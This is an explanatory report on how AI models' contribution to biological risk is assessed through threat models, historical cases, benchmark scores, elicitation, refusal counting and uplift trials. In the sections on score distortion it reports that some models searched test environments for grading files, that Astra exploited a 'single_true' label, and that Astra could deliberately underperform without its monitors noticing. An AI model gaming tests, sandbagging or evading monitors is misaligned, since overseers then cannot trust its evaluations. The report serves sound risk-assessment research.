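# Model evaluations, uplift studies and forecasts as evidence of biological risk from AI

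## Why biological risk from AI must be judged before any attack

Biological risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will help someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or a toxin. Most of the concern is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, and often images, that answer questions and can carry out tasks with tools. Scientists use them to search the literature, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. This kind of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and skills serve both beneficial research and weapons development. A model that is good at helping a vaccine laboratory is therefore, to some unknown degree, also good at helping people who want to make a weapon.

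As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with the help of AI, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, had started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. The closest thing to field data comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used its models for work that could support weapons development. All of them were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Even a full log of what someone did with a model may leave their purpose unclear. The company points to the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands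 of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must choose between acting too early, which can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data, which can leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting is unusually dangerous in biology because the missing evidence would be a catastrophic attack. Even an attack might not settle the matter, according to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* by SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI models. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI and got a little extra help from it, so investigators would have to prove that the help was decisive.

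Nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean testing a person actually building a bioweapon, as Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Even making weapon components to demonstrate what AI adds would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 modified genetic sequences to probe the screening used by DNA suppliers, but made none of them after a warning that others might see the work as weapons development. Researchers therefore have only partial and indirect evidence, and most of the disagreement is over how much weight to give it.

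### Who might attack, and by what steps

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance on a task. A threat model describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI system would help them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds its threat models from an actor, a target and a vector, which is the biological agent and the route to producing it. In one of its scenarios, a novice with basic science education works with a known agent. In another, a team of experts with laboratory access works with an enhanced or novel agent. These scenarios roughly match the lower and higher danger levels in the leading AI developers' safety policies.

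The actor matters because people start with different skills and resources. A lone novice has little or no laboratory experience. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) expects lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while physical work and lack of expertise still hold them back. An expert, meaning someone with doctoral-level or equivalent training in the relevant biology, starts much closer to being able to carry out an attack. An expert who also works in a suitable laboratory can get past the checks that stop outsiders, and safeguards built into an AI model do less to prevent misuse by such a person. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can put information into practice more easily than an individual can.

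According to the review, states would probably gain less relative uplift because they already have specialists and advanced facilities, though a modest improvement on top of those resources could matter more in absolute terms. A RAND study summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* concludes that limits on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources, but that a state may be immune to them and would have to be deterred.

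People still disagree about which of these actors AI helps most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about malicious but otherwise average people who could get from AI the intelligence they lack. But Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University infers that having the skill does not mean wanting to use it. Both views can be right, because people with the motive and people with the skill are two small and mostly separate groups. The danger from AI depends on how many people with the motive lack only what a model could give them, and that number is very hard to observe.

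In outline, an attacker has to form the intention, choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it, put it into a usable form and release it. If the aim is an epidemic, the agent then has to spread from person to person. Analysts divide these steps slightly differently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an assessment of a specialised protein model, counts seven steps from intention to release and judges, in what it acknowledges is a subjective assessment, that the model could make four of them easier.

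Under certain assumptions about how attackers and events are distributed, making several steps of an attack easier raises its chance of success, because it effectively shortens the chain of steps. The ESM3 assessment cites this mathematical result, from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in response to some researchers' view that a tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it can change the chain single-handedly. In an invented example, an attack has seven independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so the whole chain succeeds about 0.8 per cent of the time. A tool that makes one step certain doubles that chance, while a tool that raises four steps from 50 to 75 per cent multiplies it by about five. But if one remaining step is close to impossible for a given actor and AI doesn't help with it, the overall chance stays tiny however much help the actor gets with the other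 steps.

It therefore matters which steps researchers have studied. Most evaluations cover designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends starting from the steps an attacker would take, whether or not they involve AI, because pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without it.

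### Two cases and a weak base rate

The most extensive known non-state biological weapons programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult sprayed large volumes of material from vehicles and from a rooftop in and around Tokyo. Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the spraying appears to have harmed no one. Cult members who accidentally inhaled the material also reported no ill effects.

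The most likely explanation for the failure is that Aum never obtained a harmful strain. Bleek thinks the effort would probably have failed even with one, because several other obstacles remained. He stresses tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to convey in text. The programme's head had not worked with bacteria and lacked this skill. The cult's chemists were more successful, and their 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. According to a later case study, whose summary Lawfare published, the chemical programme was even more capable than that attack suggested. Aum's leader decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a ruse to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

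In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American media offices and to Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, after investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist who had since died, planned and carried out the attacks alone.

A rich group without the right skills hurt nobody, and one trained insider killed five people. Two cases are too few to establish that skill is the bottleneck, or that an AI that teaches skill is therefore dangerous. Bleek warns against generalising from a group as odd as Aum, and he attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task. A more careful group might have got further, or it might have failed at the next obstacle.

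The cases also do not yield a usable base rate, the past frequency of an event that forecasters normally start from. By Bleek's count, these are the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax bacteria, and neither caused an epidemic. A statistical rule of thumb applies when an event has not occurred in a given number of years: the highest yearly rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is three divided by the number of years. Fifty years without an event are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 6 per cent a year, and it would take 300 such years to lower that limit to 1 per cent. Modern chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, so the absence of attacks assisted by them is compatible with a rate as high as three every four years, which rules out almost nothing.

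The count is also unreliable. Aum's attempts went unrecognised at the time. Neighbours complained of a foul smell and police took samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack. Other failed attempts may never have been discovered. Even an accurate base rate would be useful only if the future resembled the past, and AI may have changed the conditions under which those earlier attempts failed.

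### Capability, uplift and risk

Because there is so little history to go on, researchers measure three different quantities that are indirectly related to the danger. Much confusion in public debate comes from mistaking a result about one for a result about another.

| Quantity | What it describes | Method | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do by itself | Model evaluation, often a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) | A score, usually set beside that of human experts |
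| Uplift | What a person gains from using the model | Uplift study, at its best a randomized controlled trial | Success with AI compared with success without it |
| Risk | How likely harm is, and how large | Structured forecasts and risk models | A probability per year, or expected deaths |

A high capability score does not guarantee uplift, because the user still has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and then do the physical work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The same article reports that models outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam in laboratory troubleshooting, but novices in the Active Site laboratory trial did no better with AI than with the internet alone.

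Uplift is only one part of an estimate of risk. Suppose a trial finds that an AI system enables an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks, in almost these terms, how much likelier a major epidemic would then become. No trial can answer that, because it also depends on how many such people would ever try, how many of them the police would stop, and how often a release would take hold. For these, Righetti uses case studies, comparisons with other rare crimes, and the judgement of specialists and practised forecasters. A risk estimate applies only to the threat model it was made for. Righetti's covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and he says that anthrax and misuse by states need separate analyses.

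SecureBio ranks the evidence from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, evaluations, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents. It compares evaluations to the test-tube stage of drug development. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and much less to run again on the next model. An uplift study large enough to detect a realistic effect costs millions, and newer models may have replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. The ranking is a fair guide to persuasiveness, but it classes forecasting exercises as theoretical arguments. This undervalues them a little, because forecasting is the only one of these methods that produces a probability of harm.

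### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers mostly use capability tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability (ruling it out). Showing that a model has such an ability and that it matters in practice (ruling it in) is much harder. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls the tests oddly one-directional because an AI that fails is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous.

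A written test can be better at ruling out danger than at confirming it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one model in ten could guide a novice through the dangerous work. Such a model would pass the test 95 per cent of the time, but half of the harmless models would pass too, because knowing the answers on paper is only part of the job. A model that fails then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the test, while a model that passes has about a 17 per cent chance.

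That reassurance depends on capability elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or removal of refusals. If careless testing means that a dangerous model passes only 60 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 8. For this reason, SecureBio regards scores as typically a lower bound on ability, and adds that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. An uplift study can also miss a real effect if it has too few participants or the wrong ones. In this field, wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so SecureBio argues for acting under more uncertainty than a drug regulator, for example, would accept.

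Once a model passes the available tests, its developer can no longer rule out the ability they test for, but this does not show that the ability exists. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Headlines easily misrepresent this as a finding that the models do give such help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found no strong evidence in the existing evaluations that LLMs enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its precautions.

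The model behind that decision, Claude Opus 4, shows how a verdict depends on the threat model. Anthropic strengthened its protections without being sure that the model had reached the relevant threshold, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recounts, and has since written of a "zone of ambiguity" between safe and dangerous. The added safeguards were aimed mostly at novices. For sophisticated users, however, Anthropic says the results clearly placed Opus 4 well below the level of meaningful help with dangerous research. By 2026 the company could no longer give that assurance about its newest models.

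### Specialised biological models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns general-purpose LLMs, which are the main subject here. Specialised biological design models are a second source of risk. They learn from biological data and design molecules or make predictions about them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra distinguishes chatbots and agents from biological tools that output genetic sequences instead of text. Other tools predict a protein's structure or propose new proteins. LLMs mostly make existing knowledge easier to use, whereas design models can suggest things that do not occur in nature. Researchers have already used a design model to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people.

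Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source, so anyone could download and alter them. The danger has been limited so far partly because a newcomer would not know what to enter into the tools or how to read the result. That barrier is weakening as developers add chat interfaces and AI agents learn to run the tools for users.

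Researchers have largely not measured how much this helps a novice or an expert. Most trials with human users have given them a chatbot, and evaluations generally test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

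## Testing what the model knows and can do by itself

Researchers test LLMs far more than they test biological design models, most often with benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed developers' safety documents in June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are popular because a developer can run the same questions on every new model and compare scores over time and between companies.

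Designers of such a test pick a bottleneck in a threat model, write questions about it, and measure how well human experts answer them. They then try to get the AI model to perform as well as it can, score its answers, and compare its score with the experts'. The choices made at each step affect what the result means.

### How SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test

Evaluators decide which bottleneck to test by judging what would stop an attacker. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, OpenAI hypothesises that laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, are one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. If the real obstacle is something else, such as getting equipment without attracting attention, even a perfect troubleshooting test would not measure whether the model helps an attacker overcome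 it.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test targets the same bottleneck. Much of laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed, a skill that people often learn from colleagues rather than textbooks and that exams, which usually ask for facts, don't test well. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed over 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse, but the team left out a small amount of material it judged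 too hazardous.

Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Usually, four to ten statements follow, and the model has to pick all the true ones.

To set the expert baseline, SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions from the areas they considered themselves best at. The virologists could use the internet, and according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they had not helped to write or review the questions they answered. They scored 22.1 per cent on average, and one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 per cent. OpenAI rounds the higher score to 31 per cent, treats it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and uses it as a warning threshold for its own models.

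The next step is capability elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the model's full abilities. They typically set the model to its highest reasoning effort and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions, and they may use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. They also decide which tools to allow. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes running one set of questions about genetic sequences with and without standard software for handling the sequences.

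Small technical faults can matter as much as these decisions. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, ran several of SecureBio's tests on 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that some of them copied a stray dollar sign from the formatting instructions into their answers, which caused the grading software to treat clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading, since the scores would otherwise have understated what those models know.

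### Why guessing fails and experts score so low

The model gets one point for a question if it selects every true statement and no false ones, and zero otherwise. If four statements are true, for example, it gets zero for selecting only three of them, or for selecting all four plus a false one. Its accuracy is the share of questions on which it gets the point.

This makes guessing almost useless. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement gets the point one time in 16 (2⁴) on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 (2¹⁰) on a question with ten. On an ordinary multiple-choice exam with four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time.

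The rule also explains how competent specialists can score 22 per cent in their own field. Suppose every question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22 per cent. At 91 per cent per statement, it is about 57 per cent, close to what the best models now score. This is only a rough illustration, because real questions vary in length and mistakes on related statements tend to go together. But it shows that a model can more than double the experts' score while being only moderately better at judging individual statements.

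### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but this only became known when SecureBio ran the test about a year later. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8 per cent and outscored 34 of the 36 experts (94 per cent) on matched questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a newer OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks, including this one.

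| Test-taker | Released | Score | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | 22.1% | SecureBio | Questions from their own specialities |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio | Full test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio | Full test |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio | Full test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio | Without OpenAI's coding-agent software |
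| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI | Refusals count as wrong |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | September 2026 | 57.8% | SecureBio, reported by OpenAI | Refused questions left out |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 56.4% | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Text-only part of a revised test |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because SecureBio revised the test in July 2026. The new version has 279 questions, and Reflection used only the 107 that need no image. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on those. Still, GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, and Beam scored 52 per cent. The best freely downloadable models appear to be close to the best closed ones on this skill, and a developer can't turn on a filter for a model that runs on someone else's computer.

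Differences of a few points mean little. For a score near 56 per cent, the margin of error is about five points either way with 322 questions, and nine or ten with 107. The choice of questions could explain the ranking among the leading models, but the gap between models and experts is much too large to be explained that way.

Each answer key records the consensus of a few specialists, which o3 was better at identifying than the virologists were. SecureBio found that individual experts did worse at this than it had expected. Its explanation is that a model has learned from advice scattered across papers, forums and patents, and so reproduces something like the wisdom of a crowd. The test compares a model with one expert who can search the web but can't ask several colleagues, as a virologist in a working laboratory would after a failed experiment. That comparison is reasonable for an isolated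 attacker but less informative about a well-staffed team.

### Knowledge tests, agent tasks and laboratory records

The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and more practical than earlier benchmarks. One of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. Epoch AI thinks many of its questions resemble a science quiz. A high score shows that a model has broad factual knowledge.

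The research organisation FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to be closer to research practice. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) describes 2,457 questions in eight categories and contrasts them with evaluations that measure only knowledge. The SeqQA questions cover 15 routine kinds of work with genetic sequences. The ProtocolQA questions introduce an error into a published laboratory procedure, describe the bad result and ask how to fix it. Epoch AI doubts that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and points out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

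The format of the questions can change the result. By 2025 models had largely saturated LAB-Bench, scoring too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them or rule anything out. OpenAI then rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers instead of multiple choice. GPT-6 Astra scored 41 per cent on this version, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54 per cent. On TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from 52 procedures that are not available online, Astra scored 48 per cent and the experts scored 36 per cent. Both tests are meant to measure troubleshooting, but their results conflict on whether the model is better at it than a good scientist.

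In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to do work. SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark has three such tasks: programming a laboratory robot, dividing a long DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make, and designing sequences that the suppliers' security screening would miss. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes them as proxies for part of the path to an attack, chosen partly because a grader can score them objectively. All the models tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and a few had perfect scores on the first or second.

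Results on agent tasks also depend on how many attempts are counted. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam succeeded in 82 per cent of its attempts at the fragment task, but it solved all ten targets at least once in three tries. On the screening task, its average was 28 per cent and its best of three was 52 per cent. The best-of-three figures are relevant to users who can recognise a good design among the failures, and the average is a better guide for everyone else. A pass also doesn't show that the design would work, because computer checks on the fragments can't establish that a supplier would accept the order or that a laboratory could join the pieces.

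Expert review sometimes casts doubt on a high score. On a harder version of the screening task, the helpful-only version of Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both criteria. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's experts then questioned how efficient and reliable the approach would be, and its practical feasibility remains uncertain.

The newest tests use records from working laboratories. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) explains that researchers spend their time interpreting incomplete evidence, reconciling conflicting results and deciding what to do next, which rarely resembles answering a single factual question. In November 2026 the company followed with BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that scientific papers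 contain charts and images selected for publication, so benchmarks built from them may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work. This criticism is fair for most of the tests above, including those that contain images.

### Where models still fail

Models are much better at explaining a result than at deciding what to do about it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tested agents on 20 decision points from real drug discovery and genomics projects. Gamow Labs, a company that produces experimental data for AI developers, built the test. Each agent saw the records available at the time but not what the laboratory did next, and its recommendation was graded against 20 to 22 criteria based on the real decision.

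The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47 per cent on criteria that required identifying something, but only 21 per cent on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In the most informative part of the study, a follow-up, Reilly and colleagues took five key decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence the agent already had. In one case the hint was to put first the experiment that would distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. Astra then got all five decisions right. It already had the knowledge it needed, but did not use it until someone who understood the problem gave it a hint. This suggests that an expert can get much more out of such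 a model than a novice can, though one run on each of five tasks is weak evidence.

The study has other weaknesses. Each agent attempted each task only once, the laboratory's decision may not have been the only sensible one, and Gamow Labs sells the kind of data that would help close the gap it reports. But other testers have also found that models lack judgement. SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol was useful to experts on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because it lacked judgement and perspective. Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing studies of only superficial relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations.

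Models also do poorly at predicting unpublished experimental results. OpenAI uses four tests of this kind to judge whether a model has reached the higher danger level, at which it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. Astra fell short of the warning line on all four. In one, the model sees measurements for about half of a set of altered versions of a human protein and has to predict the rest. Astra's best R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a warning line of 0.60. On another test, about the shells of viruses that researchers use to deliver genes, Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor's 0.529.

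Those thresholds are less well supported than the expert baselines used for troubleshooting. OpenAI acknowledges that they are difficult to set. It chose three of the four partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. A score of 0.40 shows that the model is far from perfect prediction, but it can't establish that danger begins at 0.60.

### What can distort a score

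Contamination means that a model has seen the questions or the answers during training, so it recalls answers it was supposed to work out. Designers guard against this by using unpublished material. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write down procedures they had used themselves, and required them to significantly change several steps of any procedure adapted from a publication. In the protein test, OpenAI gives the model the results for the best-studied variants and grades it only on the others.

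Agents can also find clues in the test environment. In one of OpenAI's older tests, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. It was not supposed to know that exactly one did, but some intermediate versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the environment containing "single_true". The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection saw several open-weight models, including its own, search the test environment for grading files, but that none of them found anything useful.

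The released version of Astra scored zero on the protein-binding test, compared with 7.6 per cent for its predecessor. Random picks among the five candidates should be right about one time in five. If the score simply counts correct picks, zero probably reflects how the model answered more than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI has since retired the test.

A more routine problem is that a model's score depends on how refusals are counted. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a model may refuse a test question that it could have answered. OpenAI therefore publishes two scores, one that counts refusals as failures and one that counts them as successes. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Astra's two scores were 55.8 and 63.1 per cent, which implies that it refused about 7 per cent of the questions. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give a score of about 60 per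 cent on OpenAI's figures.

How evaluators count refusals can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has an unpublished test of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, for which experts set a standard of 80 per cent. Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. It scored 63 per cent with refusals counted as wrong and 90 per cent with refusals counted as right. It was right on 86 per cent of the questions it attempted, so the lower score is mostly due to its safety training.

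Leaving refusals out of the score can still distort it, because the questions a model refuses may be the hardest or most dangerous ones, leaving a different and possibly easier test. In one round of testing, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some of its benchmarks. Testing a helpful-only version of the model avoids most of this problem, but outside testers need the developer's cooperation to get one.

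Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it does so by itself. Models are also increasingly aware of tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

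Sandbagging can make low scores misleading, but it can't explain high ones. The only low scores that are still reassuring are those on the tests for expert-level threats. OpenAI checked two of these results, from the tests using coronavirus and protein data, with a new helpful-only model. It scored 0.45 instead of 0.42 on the coronavirus test and 0.35 instead of 0.40 on the protein test, so refusals probably weren't hiding much ability. Both versions could still have underperformed for other reasons.

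Outsiders can judge these problems only if developers describe their tests, and often they don't. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed published model reports and found that all of them covered some things poorly, including sample questions and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Epoch AI found in 2025 that four of the eight developers it examined, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing showing whether they had tested for biological risk. Even Anthropic, which published the most, left some things unclear. For example, it set one warning line at five times a baseline score of 25 per cent, which would be 125 per cent, and did not give the range of possible scores.

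Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing the questions would contaminate the test and an attacker could learn from a detailed scoring guide. Epoch AI accepts these reasons but thinks they don't explain all the missing details, such as who did the testing or how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. Developers also have an incentive to find less danger, since finding it means extra work and delay. Epoch AI suggests that tests by outside bodies may deserve more trust, and by then RAND's analyses had together covered over 30 models. However, outside testers often lacked access to the newest models before release, and sometimes did not name the models they had tested.

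### From score to danger

In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks, which helped to rule out danger at the time. Epoch AI found that by mid-2025 models clearly scored above experts on most of these tests and were approaching perfect scores. WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, with the Virology Capabilities Test the exception.

The test can still measure improvement, since the best models get around four questions in ten wrong. But it can no longer rule out the ability it was built to detect, because the leading models all score far above the expert baseline. The same is true of a companion test on dangerous human pathogens. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48 and 61 per cent on that test, while 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert.

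Nobody knows how high a perfect model would score. SecureBio noticed consistent cases in which models disagreed with the experts' answer key, and the experts may be wrong in some of them. Progress on the related tests has slowed. Astra scored 65.9 per cent on the human pathogen test, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5, and did worse on World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, with 61.6 per cent against 67.6. We can't tell from the scores alone whether models are getting close to a practical ceiling or whether the differences come from chance or from different test conditions.

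Developers have responded by changing what they test for. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four novice-level tests because they are saturated, and as a precaution it treats Astra as potentially able to help novices. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Its tests now concentrate on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. The aim is still to rule out dangerous capabilities, but for a more demanding threat model.

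These results do not show that the models are dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio says explicitly that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. A specialist has also already picked out the relevant details for each question, and a novice would not have that help. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and the test covers what happens next. Researchers can check this directly by giving the questions to novices with and without a model, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does.

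These evaluations omit the physical steps. Some sceptics hold that the decisive tacit knowledge is manual skill, which no written exam can test. Others stress that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks both objections have some force and that existing evaluations barely address them. But it doesn't find them conclusive, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, not all tacit knowledge is manual, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

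Critics had doubted the evidence well before models reached these scores. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a claim of increased risk needs both a sound threat model and a rigorous way of testing it. They reviewed research on LLMs as sources of information and planning help, and on specialised biological tools. They judged the studies to be early, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency, and concluded that the literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the models of that time. The paper predates SecureBio's virology results, so it is best read as a record of how little anyone had measured by the end of 2024, and its criticism of the methods has held up better than its conclusion about risk.

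Six months later, with stronger models and the virology results available, Epoch AI still found the evidence weak, but largely backed Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4. This is compatible with Peppin and colleagues' finding that research had not shown a danger, because Epoch AI was asking whether research could rule one out. It couldn't, since the tests covered a decent part of the path to a weapon and models were doing well on them. Whether someone supports the precautions depends on whether they want proof of safety before relaxing them or proof of harm before accepting restrictions, and another multiple-choice benchmark is unlikely to change their mind. Epoch AI suggested trials in real laboratories at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running one for every new model would cost too much.

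## Measuring uplift on planning and question tasks

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most researchers studying how much an AI model helps people have started with written tasks. They ask participants, some with an LLM and some without, to answer hard biology questions, write out a laboratory procedure or plan a hypothetical attack. Written tasks can also cover stages of an attack that would be unsafe to rehearse.

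### How an uplift study works

Researchers start from a threat model and recruit people who resemble the attacker in it. Students or people with no scientific training usually stand in for novices, and biologists with doctorates stand in for experts. Participants never match the attacker exactly. The students in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had a median age of 25 and were more experienced than the company had expected, so it did not draw strong conclusions about students in general.

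The control group should have whatever an attacker could use without the model, which usually means the internet. Internet access without AI has become harder to arrange because search engines now show AI-written answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A control group with today's ordinary search engines would be more realistic, but the comparison would show only what a new model adds to the AI help everyone already has.

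A randomized controlled trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Otherwise, the people who are already good at biology might end up mostly in the group with the model, and their skill would look like uplift. Some studies instead have each person answer some questions with AI and others without it. These studies need fewer people because they compare each participant with themselves, but the two sets of questions have to be equally hard.

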